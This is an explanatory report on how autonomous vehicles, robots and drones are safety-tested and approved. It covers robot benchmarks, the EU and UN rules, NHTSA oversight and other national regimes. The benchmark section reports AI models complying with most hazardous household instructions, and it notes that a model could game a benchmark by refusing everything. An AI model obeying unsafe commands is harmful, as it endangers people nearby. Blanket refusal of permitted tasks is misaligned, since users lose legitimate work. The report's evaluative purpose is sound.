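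Oz does not always behave the same way, even in an unchanged field. In 23 of the 80 fields, it passed some of the five runs and failed others. Five runs make ten pairs per field, so the 80 fields give 800 pairs of identical tests. The published counts imply that the verdicts differ in 104 of these pairs, or 13%. Comparing single runs of two versions would therefore raise a false alarm about one time in eight. The tester should instead run each version many times and compare the failure rates.

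### Robot arms and humanoids

For a robot arm, the usual pass rule checks the final state. After the instruction "pick the apple", the robot passes if it is holding the apple, even if it knocked over a glass on the way. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compared the arm's path before and after a change to the test:

| Change | Expected effect on the path |
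|---|---|
| "Pick" becomes "grab" | Almost none |
| An extra object appears, far from the apple | Almost none |
| The light changes slightly | Almost none |
| "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | A clear change |
| The apple moves | A change of similar size |

They measured the difference between two paths by the *Fréchet distance*. Imagine a person on one path and a dog on the other, both walking from start to finish without turning back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest lead that would let them do it. For the last test in the table, the distance *d* has to satisfy

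*α* × (distance the apple moved) ≤ *d* ≤ *β* × (distance the apple moved)

If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 2, and the apple moves 10 centimetres, the path should change by between 5 and 20 centimetres. A smaller change suggests that the robot is ignoring the apple's new position, and a larger one suggests erratic movement.

Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on two simulated robots, with four tasks and five *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Comparing the tests in each pair revealed several kinds of failure besides unfinished tasks. But an arm that knocks over the same glass every time can pass all five comparisons, and an arm that throws the apple after being told "Don't pick the apple" can pass that comparison because its path has changed. Valle and colleagues recommend checking the final state as well.

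Neither kind of rule covers contact with people. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Testers should therefore also run contact tests with the feature off, to find out whether the robot's other protections, such as force and speed limits, are enough.

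Humanoid robots also need balance tests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest model can control a whole humanoid as it walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it on a low shelf. A test of that task should vary the amount of water in the can, because the weight shifts as the robot bends. It should also include an emergency stop while the robot is halfway down, with a dummy where a person might be standing.

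### Is the instruction safe here?

Some robots take spoken or written instructions through a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Whether an instruction is dangerous can depend on the situation. For example, "Pass her the coffee" is fine if she is an adult, but not if she is two years old and the coffee is hot.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests in three parts. In the first, models judge the risk and severity of injuries based on text, images or video. The second checks whether they respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as the force it may use. In the third, they have to recognise danger as it develops in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, every major model tested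 violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which have since been replaced.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses to send unsafe commands to the robot's other software and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's new reasoning model for robots, is its safest so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how far the 30% has fallen. A newer benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), combines 1,092 tasks based on a single moment with 540 that unfold over time.

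Other benchmarks let a model act in a simulated home. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of them. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The models refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions, and the worst model complied with 69% of the detailed ones. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that perceived their surroundings well refused almost nothing, so recognising a danger is evidently a different skill from acting on it. In a third benchmark, IS-Bench, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. A benchmark therefore also has to include safe tasks, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

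#### Why good answers are not safe movements

A model can correctly answer a question about hot coffee while the robot it controls crushes the cup. Gemini Robotics ER 2 produces only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). A separate model turns its plans into movement, so testing the text doesn't measure the robot's grip, balance or braking.

A written test also leaves out response time. If the reasoning model takes one second to call the stop function, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will travel a metre before it starts to brake, but the model's score will be the same as if it had answered instantly.

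*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots with AI models, arranges benchmarks on a scale from fixed questions to closed-loop physical simulation. Household simulators are further along that scale than written questions, but a model usually acts in them through ready-made commands such as "pick up" and "switch on". The simulator carries out the movement, so the model never has to control the robot's arm.

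Fixed questions are still worth asking because they cost little to run, and a model that would hand hot coffee to a toddler in a written test shouldn't control a robot. But Jindal and colleagues compare their work with industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508, which sets reliability levels for safety functions. For a function in continuous use, even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Converting a percentage of wrong answers into failures per hour would require knowing how often the robot faces such situations and how the rest of the robot responds to a mistake.

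### A hospital delivery robot, worked through

Suppose that a wheeled robot carries medicines along a hospital corridor. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it has to stop within 30 centimetres of its destination, which are the limits Chur and colleagues use for an imaginary restaurant robot. The other figures here are invented. The engineers start with what can vary:

| Dimension | Values |
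|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.8 to 3 metres wide, doors open or shut, beds parked on either side |
| People | Walking at 0.2 to 1.5 metres per second, on crutches, in wheelchairs or pushing beds |
| Conditions | Daylight, night lighting, a freshly mopped floor |
| Task | Different destinations, with loads from 0 to 40 kg |
| Robot | Full or low battery, sensors working or faulty |

One edge case combines ordinary events in a hospital corridor. The corridor is 2.4 metres wide, and a parked bed hides a doorway. A patient with a drip stand steps backwards out of the doorway, 0.8 metres in front of the robot, and stops. A porter is approaching from the other end with a second bed.

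The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8² / (2 × 1) = 0.56 metres

to stop. It stops 24 centimetres from the patient.

Next, the engineers add a fault. Just as the patient appears, the laser scanner freezes and repeats its last reading for half a second. The robot travels another 0.4 metres before it reacts, which increases its total stopping distance to 0.96 metres, and it hits the patient at about 0.57 metres per second.

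There are at least two remedies. The software could check the age of each reading and start braking within 0.3 seconds of the last fresh one, which restores the 24-centimetre gap but causes needless stops whenever the scanner is briefly late. Or the robot could slow to 0.4 metres per second beside hidden doorways. It would then stop within 0.4 metres even with the fault, but each delivery would take a few seconds longer.

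The pass rule has four parts:

- While moving, the robot stays at least 20 centimetres from people and never exceeds 0.8 metres per second.
- If the scanner fails, the robot stops and stays still until it has fresh readings.
- Within ten seconds of stopping, it leaves enough room for the porter's bed. If it can't move safely, it calls staff and releases its brakes so that they can push it aside.
- Unless the fault is permanent, it reaches its destination within three minutes.

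The third part is needed because stopping isn't always safe in a hospital. If the robot, which is 0.6 metres wide, stops beside the 1-metre-wide parked bed, it leaves 0.8 metres of corridor, too little for another bed. The fourth part prevents a robot that never moves from passing the test.

The engineers run the scenario with and without the fault, varying the patient's timing and speed. For each version, they need 59 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. They should then repeat some of the passes in a real corridor with a dummy and a real drip stand, because a simulated scanner may detect a thin, shiny pole more reliably than a real scanner would.

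## How does an approval authority check a manufacturer's tests?

An approval authority reads the manufacturer's argument, audits the company, and tests a small sample of the claims on a real vehicle. It can't repeat everything the manufacturer has done. The maker of the shuttle bus, for example, might submit results from millions of simulated runs, hundreds of track tests and a year of trial driving.

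### One application in the European Union

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer applies for approval under the European Commission's 2022 rules. Approval would give it access to only a small market at first, because the EU's small-series scheme limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, the Commission added requirements for automated valet parking so that it could lift the limit for that use first. The same amendment barely changed the procedure for checking the manufacturer's tests.

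#### The documents

The manufacturer prepares three sets of documents:

- **The information document.** This is a short summary of the system, and it becomes part of the approval.
- **The formal package.** This describes the ODD, everything the system senses and controls, the hardware and software versions, and what the shuttle does when a part fails. It even covers the materials around each sensor and the tolerance on its mounting angle. The authority has to keep the package available for at least ten years after production ends.
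- **The confidential analysis.** This contains the hazard analysis and the plans and results of the manufacturer's tests. The manufacturer keeps it, also for ten years after production ends, and opens it to inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

The arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also means that assessors may have to study the most important evidence in the manufacturer's own building.

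#### The safety argument

Assessors check the hazard analysis in two ways. They start from a danger, such as hitting a pedestrian, and look for anything in the design that could cause it. They also start from a component, such as the front laser scanner, and ask what happens when it fails. The analysis must also cover passengers who misuse the shuttle, lost connections, poor maintenance and mistakes by remote operators.

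The manufacturer has to show that the shuttle is no riskier than a manually driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Without the second requirement, a shuttle with a poor record around pedestrians could still be approved if it was very safe when following other vehicles.

The authority spot-checks the argument to see whether it is logical, whether the engineers have built what it describes, and whether they have completed a robust set of tests. Nobody checks the whole argument in detail. An assessor might pick one hazard, such as the shuttle releasing its brakes when a lamp post hides a pedestrian, and trace it from the analysis to a requirement, a piece of software and a test result.

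If one in ten hazards has a break in this trail, checking 20 hazards at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one break. If only one in 100 does, the chance falls to 18%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing widespread carelessness than a single serious mistake. Assessors can improve their odds by choosing the hazards that worry them most.

#### The audit of the safety management system

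The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to manage safety from design to the end of service. The authority or its technical service audits these processes, including how the company tracks and fixes failures and releases new software. An auditor could pick a simulated crash from six months ago and ask who saw it, what they changed and whether anyone ran the test again.

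The company also has to arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years. Since March 2026, its safety management has had to cover every organisation that helps develop, make or deploy the system. For the shuttle, this could include the company that runs the remote control room.

The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still qualifies for it, and must withdraw it if the manufacturer doesn't fix major problems immediately. A manufacturer that loses its certificate may also lose the approval of the vehicle.

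#### The tests

Because approval may not rest on simulation alone, the authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Some of the details are quite specific:

| Test | What the Commission requires |
|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | At least five minutes, including a vehicle that swerves ahead and one that drives close alongside |
| Turning right | A cyclist going straight on at 15 km/h, whose path the vehicle has to cross |
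| Following | A vehicle ahead that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more |
| Cut-ins | Some that the vehicle can avoid and some that it can't |
| Harmless objects | No braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for something like a manhole lid |

The last test is useful because a shuttle that braked hard for everything might do well in many of the others.

The manufacturer declares the limits of its system, and the authority then chooses which combinations of values to test. For a crossing pedestrian, it might choose a shuttle speed of 27 km/h and a bend in the road. The manufacturer can read the list of scenarios in the rules, but it can't pick values that suit its software. The authority records the values it chose so that someone else can repeat the test, and it can add other scenarios from the ODD.

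Assessors also check how the shuttle behaves in real traffic and how it responds when they inject a fault, such as a frozen reading from the laser scanner.

The results have to meet the performance requirements and match the manufacturer's documents. If the shuttle stops at a fallen traffic cone when, according to the documents, it drives round one, nobody is in danger, but the assessor has learned that the documents are wrong. For conditions that the assessors don't test, the manufacturer has to show by other means that the shuttle is safe. If the track tests take place in dry weather, for example, the evidence that the shuttle can drive safely in rain may come largely from the manufacturer.

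#### Who does the assessing

Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. They must also understand how cybersecurity affects safety. They can prove this competence with qualifications or training records. The Commission also requires any other technical knowledge the work needs, but it doesn't name statistics or machine learning, which an assessor would need to judge many of the methods in a modern safety case.

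The technical service reports to the authority on why it chose each test, how the vehicle performed and whether the results matched the documents. The authority then makes its decision and attaches the assessment results to the approval certificate. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has added guidance on the authority's tests to the earlier guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, to help authorities in different countries apply the rules the same way.

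### The new UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 June. The two texts share most of their technical content. A manufacturer needs:

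- an audited safety management system
- credible evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world tests
- a safety case
- a system for monitoring its vehicles in service and reporting problems.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from the United Nations notification of 30 July to object, so it will take effect in January 2027 unless enough of them object to block it. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it on that date. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published by UN News in June, incorrectly gave a waiting period of roughly one month.

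#### Why there are two texts

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which if one country's authority approves the shuttle, other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the assessment. They therefore all rely on the first authority's competence. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that only receive approvals. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

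Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that has no system of mutual recognition. Countries that vote for a global regulation have to consider adopting it into their own law, but they decide what to adopt. Countries that don't require government approval before sale, such as the United States, can therefore use the same technical requirements as those that do. National rules can also differ from the global regulation. For example, GlobalAutoRegs records that China based a national regulation on the draft but added more detailed provisions.

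#### Why there are fewer fixed tests

Neither text relies mainly on fixed tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the global regulation sets no single performance measure.

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, in whatever ODD the manufacturer chooses. A test of emergency braking from 60 km/h would be impossible for the shuttle and too easy for a motorway lorry. Fixed tests also cover only a few points in the ODD, and manufacturers can tune their software to them. Without fixed tests, however, much more depends on the assessor. The new rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but they don't specify how close the shuttle may come to a pedestrian in a particular test.

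The negotiators are already working on changes and expect at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also reports that the United Kingdom, in a paper for their October meeting, listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. The United Kingdom asked whether to align the chapter on assessment with the rest, simplify it or remove it.

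Another British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier that sells one system to several carmakers could then avoid repeated assessments. However, the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

### How an assessor chooses a confirmatory test

Under Regulation 185, the assessor can run confirmatory tests to check claims in the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance on choosing these tests, which the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The assessor can use the description of the system, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case to choose tests. A test may be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the shuttle, a test outside the ODD could check that it stops safely when snow begins to fall. Confirmatory tests can also be virtual if the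 simulator is suitable.

SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed a narrower purpose for confirmatory tests in the same month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would verify that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate, except for real-world tests that nobody can repeat exactly. An assessor who noticed a missing scenario would ask the manufacturer for more evidence, under a protocol that both sides agree on.

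The difference matters when the manufacturer has never run the scenario that worries the assessor. The Commission's wording seems to let the assessor stage it directly. Under SAE's approach, the manufacturer would usually run it first, with time to prepare. Asking for evidence is cheaper for the authority and can cover many more scenarios, but an unexpected test better shows whether the software can handle situations its developers haven't tested.

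GlobalAutoRegs notes that the draft guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. A manufacturer that disagrees with an assessor could therefore still argue about what the regulation itself requires.

#### A worked example

Suppose that the shuttle's safety case contains this claim: at 30 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. All the figures here are invented. The manufacturer assumes that the shuttle starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and slows down at 4 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, it needs

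8.33 × 0.3 + 8.33² / (2 × 4) ≈ 11.2 metres

to stop, which leaves a gap of 0.8 metres.

The assessor looks for the weakest part of the evidence, which is probably the evidence on how the camera performs in rain. According to the manufacturer's simulation handbook, the simulator models rain on the road but not on the camera lens. The manufacturer did its track tests on a wet surface under a clear sky, so it has never tested the camera with water on it. If drops on the lens delay detection by 0.1 seconds, the shuttle travels another 0.83 metres and the gap disappears. The evidence on braking is probably stronger, because the simulated stopping positions on wet roads were within 30 centimetres of those on the track.

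The assessor therefore asks for a track test with artificial rain falling on the shuttle. A dummy in dark clothes steps out 12 metres ahead. The shuttle makes ten runs with a wet lens and ten with a dry one, all on the same wet surface. The assessor needs the dry-lens runs to tell whether a collision was due to the camera or the brakes.

| Dry lens | Wet lens | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with 0.8 m to spare | Stops with 0.8 m to spare | The claim holds in this rain, and the gap in the simulator makes no difference here |
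| Stops with 0.8 m to spare | Stops with 0.2 m to spare | The claim holds, but water on the lens costs about 0.07 seconds, so heavier rain needs testing |
| Stops with 0.8 m to spare | Hits the dummy | The claim is false in this rain, and the simulated runs can't support it |
| Hits the dummy | Hits the dummy | The lens can't be the only problem, and all the simulated results for wet roads are in doubt |

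Even if the authority's test produces no collisions in ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test can show that the manufacturer overlooked something important, but the manufacturer still needs its own, much larger set of tests to show that failures are rare.

Now suppose the wet lens delays braking by 0.3 seconds. The shuttle hits the dummy at about 13 km/h. The manufacturer could fit a lens cleaner, exclude heavy rain from the ODD, or limit the shuttle to 20 km/h when it rains. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would stop in 5.5 metres and could tolerate an extra delay of more than a second. The manufacturer would then have to test the change and correct the safety case. The assessor should also ask which other claims depend on simulated rain.

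#### When the two sides get different results

GlobalAutoRegs describes an August 2026 proposal for what should happen after an apparent failure. The assessor would give the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same test. If the manufacturer gets consistent results, it would develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If its results differ, the two sides would discuss why and agree on what to do next.

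This is fair to the manufacturer, since the assessor may have made a mistake, such as using a dummy that the laser scanner can't detect properly. But results can also differ because the shuttle fails only some of the time, so the two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand and compare failure rates.

The problem may get worse with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to deciding how to drive. In another paper for the October meeting, Japan said it can be hard to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed examining these issues before deciding whether to change the rules.

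### What happens after approval

The Commission's rules for driverless vehicles already require manufacturers to report on their vehicles in service. The deadlines depend on what happened:

| Event | When the manufacturer has to report it |
|---|---|
| A collision that injures someone who needs medical help, sets off an airbag or causes serious damage | Without delay |
| Driving outside the ODD, or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary | Within one month if it needs a remedy, and in the yearly report |
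| A new safety-relevant scenario | Within one month if the manufacturer changed the system because of a serious new risk, and in the yearly report |
| Passenger errors, lost connections, cybersecurity problems, tampering or poor maintenance | In the yearly report |

The Commission mentions a damage threshold but doesn't give its value. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance includes reporting templates that define such thresholds. Without such definitions, two manufacturers with identical vehicles could report very different numbers of serious events.

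The yearly report also has to show that the vehicles are performing as the authority expected when it approved them. Suppose the shuttle's safety case predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 hours. In its first year, the fleet runs for 12,000 hours and makes 24 emergency stops, twice as many as predicted. If the prediction were right and the stops were independent, the chance of seeing 24 or more would be about 1 in 700. There may be more pedestrians in the business park than the manufacturer assumed, or the shuttle may be detecting them too late. The authority can ask for the underlying data to find out.

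Deaths are much too rare for this kind of check. At the Commission's target rate, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would cause only 0.6 deaths a year on average.

Authorities therefore need warning signs that occur more often. The European Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of everyday driving. Its October 2026 paper gives a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision (TTC). A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. These results are promising, but they come from human drivers. A driverless vehicle that reacts faster might follow other vehicles more closely without being more dangerous, so authorities would need to check the measures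 again on automated fleets.

#### Turning an event into a scenario

Suppose a pedestrian with a large umbrella steps off the kerb in the rain, and the shuttle brakes hard and stops 20 centimetres away. Nobody is hurt, but the manufacturer should treat the event as a possible gap in its tests.

The shuttle has to record the time, the place, the software version and the reason for the emergency braking. The Commission's list of required data doesn't include camera images or the paths of other road users, so the engineers also need the shuttle's sensor recordings. They use these to build a concrete scenario with the pedestrian's actual path and speed, and run it with the software version that was on the shuttle.

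If the simulated shuttle stops with three metres to spare, the simulation has failed to reproduce whatever delayed the real one. Perhaps the simulated pedestrians never carry umbrellas, or the camera model makes umbrellas too easy to detect. The engineers have to correct the simulation before they change the shuttle's software. Otherwise, the changed software could pass the test without the fault being fixed, since the original software would have passed too.

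Once the simulation reproduces the near miss, the testers vary the umbrella's size and angle, the rain and the pedestrian's speed over ranges of values, and search for combinations that end in a collision. They should also test similar situations, such as a person carrying a large box, because a fix that works only for umbrellas would leave the wider problem unsolved.

After the repair, the engineers run the new scenarios together with the old ones to check that the change hasn't made the shuttle worse at something else. They update the estimate of how often the situation occurs, correct the safety case and keep the new scenarios for testing every later version. If the near miss revealed a serious new risk and the manufacturer changed the software because of it, the manufacturer has to report within one month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. The authority can then use that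 scenario when it chooses tests for the next manufacturer's shuttle.

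## Who checks the tests in other countries and for other robots?

In the European Union, an approval authority studies the manufacturer's evidence before a driverless vehicle goes on sale, and it can refuse approval. In the United States, the federal regulator may learn little about a vehicle's driving software until the vehicle is carrying passengers. Most other regimes fall between these two. An outside body checks the robot before it starts work, but its approval may cover only a single route, flight area or ship.

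### The United States: certify first, answer questions later

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can test vehicles, demand records, investigate defects and order recalls. But none of the standards measures how well an ADS drives, so a manufacturer can certify a driverless car without showing anyone its scenarios, pass rules or simulator. There is also no federal rule on when simulation counts as evidence, because no federal approval depends on it.

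Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard, although the car has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, before NHTSA began auditing that certification. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit opened on 3 September 2026, the same day Tesla began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin, Texas. NHTSA is examining the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. Even completely satisfactory answers from Tesla won't show how often the software fails.

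#### Exemptions

The closest thing to federal approval is an exemption, which a manufacturer may apply for if its vehicle can't meet a standard. NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments and publish its decision. NHTSA used to attach one fixed set of conditions to an exemption, or none. Under the process in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), an exemption can come with an operating permission that matches what the ADS can do now, and NHTSA can change the permission later. The shuttle bus might start at low speed in one business park and get access to public roads once its software improves.

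The weakness is that missing equipment, rather than the driving software, triggers the review. A shuttle without a brake pedal may need an exemption, but an ordinary car running the same software doesn't. In March 2026 NHTSA also proposed that vehicles without manual controls should no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or a defroster. This is sensible, since nobody drives these vehicles by looking through the windscreen, but each such change would remove a reason for NHTSA to look at a driverless vehicle before its release.

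#### Crash reports

NHTSA gets most of its information after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an order that currently requires 106 named companies to report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was running during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline is five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. Some less serious crashes go into a monthly report, with a damage threshold of $1,000.

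From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS. Its discussions with companies about their reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026, though the investigation and recall counts also include driver-assistance systems. In March 2026, NHTSA estimated that companies would have to report about 5,425 ADS crashes a year, more than five times the 2025 pace. Either NHTSA expects fleets to grow quickly or its estimate is much too high.

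Anyone can download the reports, which most regimes don't allow. But they don't include the number of miles driven, so a company with 50 crashes may have a lower crash rate than one with five. They also leave out near misses, which the European Commission's reporting rules partly cover.

#### What NHTSA's 2026 documents could change

In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft of what became Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It asked whether the tests were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with American standards, how they would affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. The United States voted for the regulation in June. If it decides it can't adopt the regulation, it is expected to explain why in writing.

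The safety case will be the hardest part to adopt. A federal standard has to be objective, and manufacturers have to be able to check for themselves that their vehicles comply. A braking distance meets both requirements, but a safety case is an argument, and competent assessors can disagree about whether it is convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, raised this problem in its comments.

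NHTSA has also begun work on federal performance requirements for ADS, which it announced on 10 March. It plans to identify the driving skills a system needs and assess each with repeatable tests. Such tests would fit self-certification well, but manufacturers could tune their software to them. The work is at an early stage, so no such standard is in force.

NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement for the agency's 2017 guidance, to be published one chapter at a time. NHTSA described the plan to the UN negotiators in an October paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, possible chapters include safety cases, safety management, driving skills, and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies". Advice on simulation would probably go in the last of these. NHTSA (2026) has also told Congress that it is researching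 how to verify and validate simulation models of ADS. Comments on the guidance are open until 31 July 2027, and the final version will be voluntary for companies.

Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists options for Congress that include telling NHTSA to change how it evaluates automated vehicles, leaving things as they are, or reducing federal involvement.

#### State permits

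U.S. states control who may drive on their roads, and some require permits for driverless vehicles. California has the best-known system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. To carry paying passengers, companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Both agencies can suspend a permit, so California has a power to refuse permission that the federal government lacks.

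But the state does not run its own driving tests. The company certifies that it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble its ODD and that it considers the vehicle safe. The permit rules have not set a standard for how accurate a simulator must be.

In 2025, the department proposed stricter rules, including a requirement that companies test cars for at least 50,000 miles before moving to the next type of permit. This would exclude companies that have barely tested, but 50,000 miles is weak statistical evidence of safety. By the formula for crash-free miles, driving that far without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash every 17,000 miles. That is about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used.

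### Voluntary audits and UL 4600

Because no federal body approves the software, some American developers hire outside auditors. One standard they can use is UL 4600, which covers the evaluation of autonomous products and was first published by the standards organisation UL in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case should address, but it doesn't set driving tests, a required mileage or a maximum failure rate. Simulation results can support the safety case if the developer justifies relying on them.

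Suppose the shuttle's developer claims that it will stop for a pedestrian on a wet road. An auditor using UL 4600 could ask whether the safety case considers water on the camera lens, and could reject the argument if it doesn't. An approval authority would ask the same question, but it could also test the shuttle in artificial rain and keep it off the market if it hit the dummy. The auditor has no such power, and the developer can choose the auditor, limit the audit to part of the safety case, and keep an unfavourable report private.

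An audit can still be useful, because a developer may show a hired auditor confidential test results that it would not send to a regulator, and can fix problems before anyone gets hurt. But an announcement that a company has "passed an audit" means little unless it gives the audit's scope, the software version and the unresolved findings.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discussed UL 4600 along with voluntary approaches to oversight, but NHTSA has not made the standard compulsory. In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national programme, AV STEP. According to a summary by the trade association NTEA, *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, applications would include independent assessments of a company's safety processes. NHTSA would therefore have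 read these assessments. Its July 2026 account of its recent work does not list AV STEP.

### Britain, China and Singapore

**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves Britain towards approval before use. The government will have to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. The safety principles used to make that decision must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

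Most of this is not yet operating. The government aims to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it announced that small pilots of commercial passenger services could start from spring 2026 under a separate permit. The Act leaves the conditions for simulation to regulations and the safety principles, so a developer can't tell from the Act alone how many track tests its simulations might replace.

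**China.** China already checks vehicles before use, but mainly through pilot programs. Manufacturers in its national pilot for automated cars must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. In December 2025, the industry ministry gave its first conditional approvals to two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions but still need a driver to take over on request. It restricted both to particular roads and speeds. Driverless taxis operate mostly under separate city permits.

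The general national standard for automated driving, GB/T 44721-2024, is only recommended, as the "T" indicates. The ministry has drafted a mandatory standard, based on the UN work, that would take effect in July 2027. Until then, the conditions of each pilot program matter more than the national standard.

**Singapore.** The Land Transport Authority makes developers pass tests in stages. A vehicle has to handle basic driving on a closed circuit before it can go on public roads with a safety operator. It needs further assessments before the developer can reduce supervision or expand the service. The authority can therefore refuse the next step without ending the trial. Assessors can watch the vehicle drive on a test circuit at Nanyang Technological University, which gives them better evidence than a written application. Singapore's 2017 trial rules have no general conditions for accepting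 simulation results.

The main advantage of staged approval is that each stage produces evidence for the next. Its weakness is that vehicles may pass the early stages because those stages are easy. Six months of driving on quiet streets with a safety operator provides little evidence of how a driverless service would perform at a busy junction.

### Drones: the check depends on the flight

European aviation authorities usually assess each higher-risk drone operation instead of approving the drone for every possible use. The operator can apply using a *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first scores the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores determine a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence.

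Suppose a delivery drone 2 metres across flies at up to 30 metres per second over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Version 2.5 of the method gives it a ground-risk score of 6. If it is unlikely to meet other aircraft, the operation falls into level V, and in the EU the drone needs a type certificate from the aviation safety agency, EASA. A very reliable parachute can lower the score by two points. The operation then falls into level III, which doesn't require a type certificate.

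This makes the parachute's test results very valuable to the operator, so at the highest level of assurance SORA requires a competent third party to validate the claim. At the lowest level the operator only has to declare that it meets a requirement, and at the middle level it has to provide evidence. That evidence can come from simulation, but the operator has to justify that the simulated environment is valid. For example, a simulation without gusts would be poor evidence that a parachute works over a windy suburb.

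Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has used its own version of SORA since 2025. Authorities can refuse an operation or limit where, how high and in what weather the drone flies. They generally publish the method but not each operator's test results.

### Ships: flag states and classification societies

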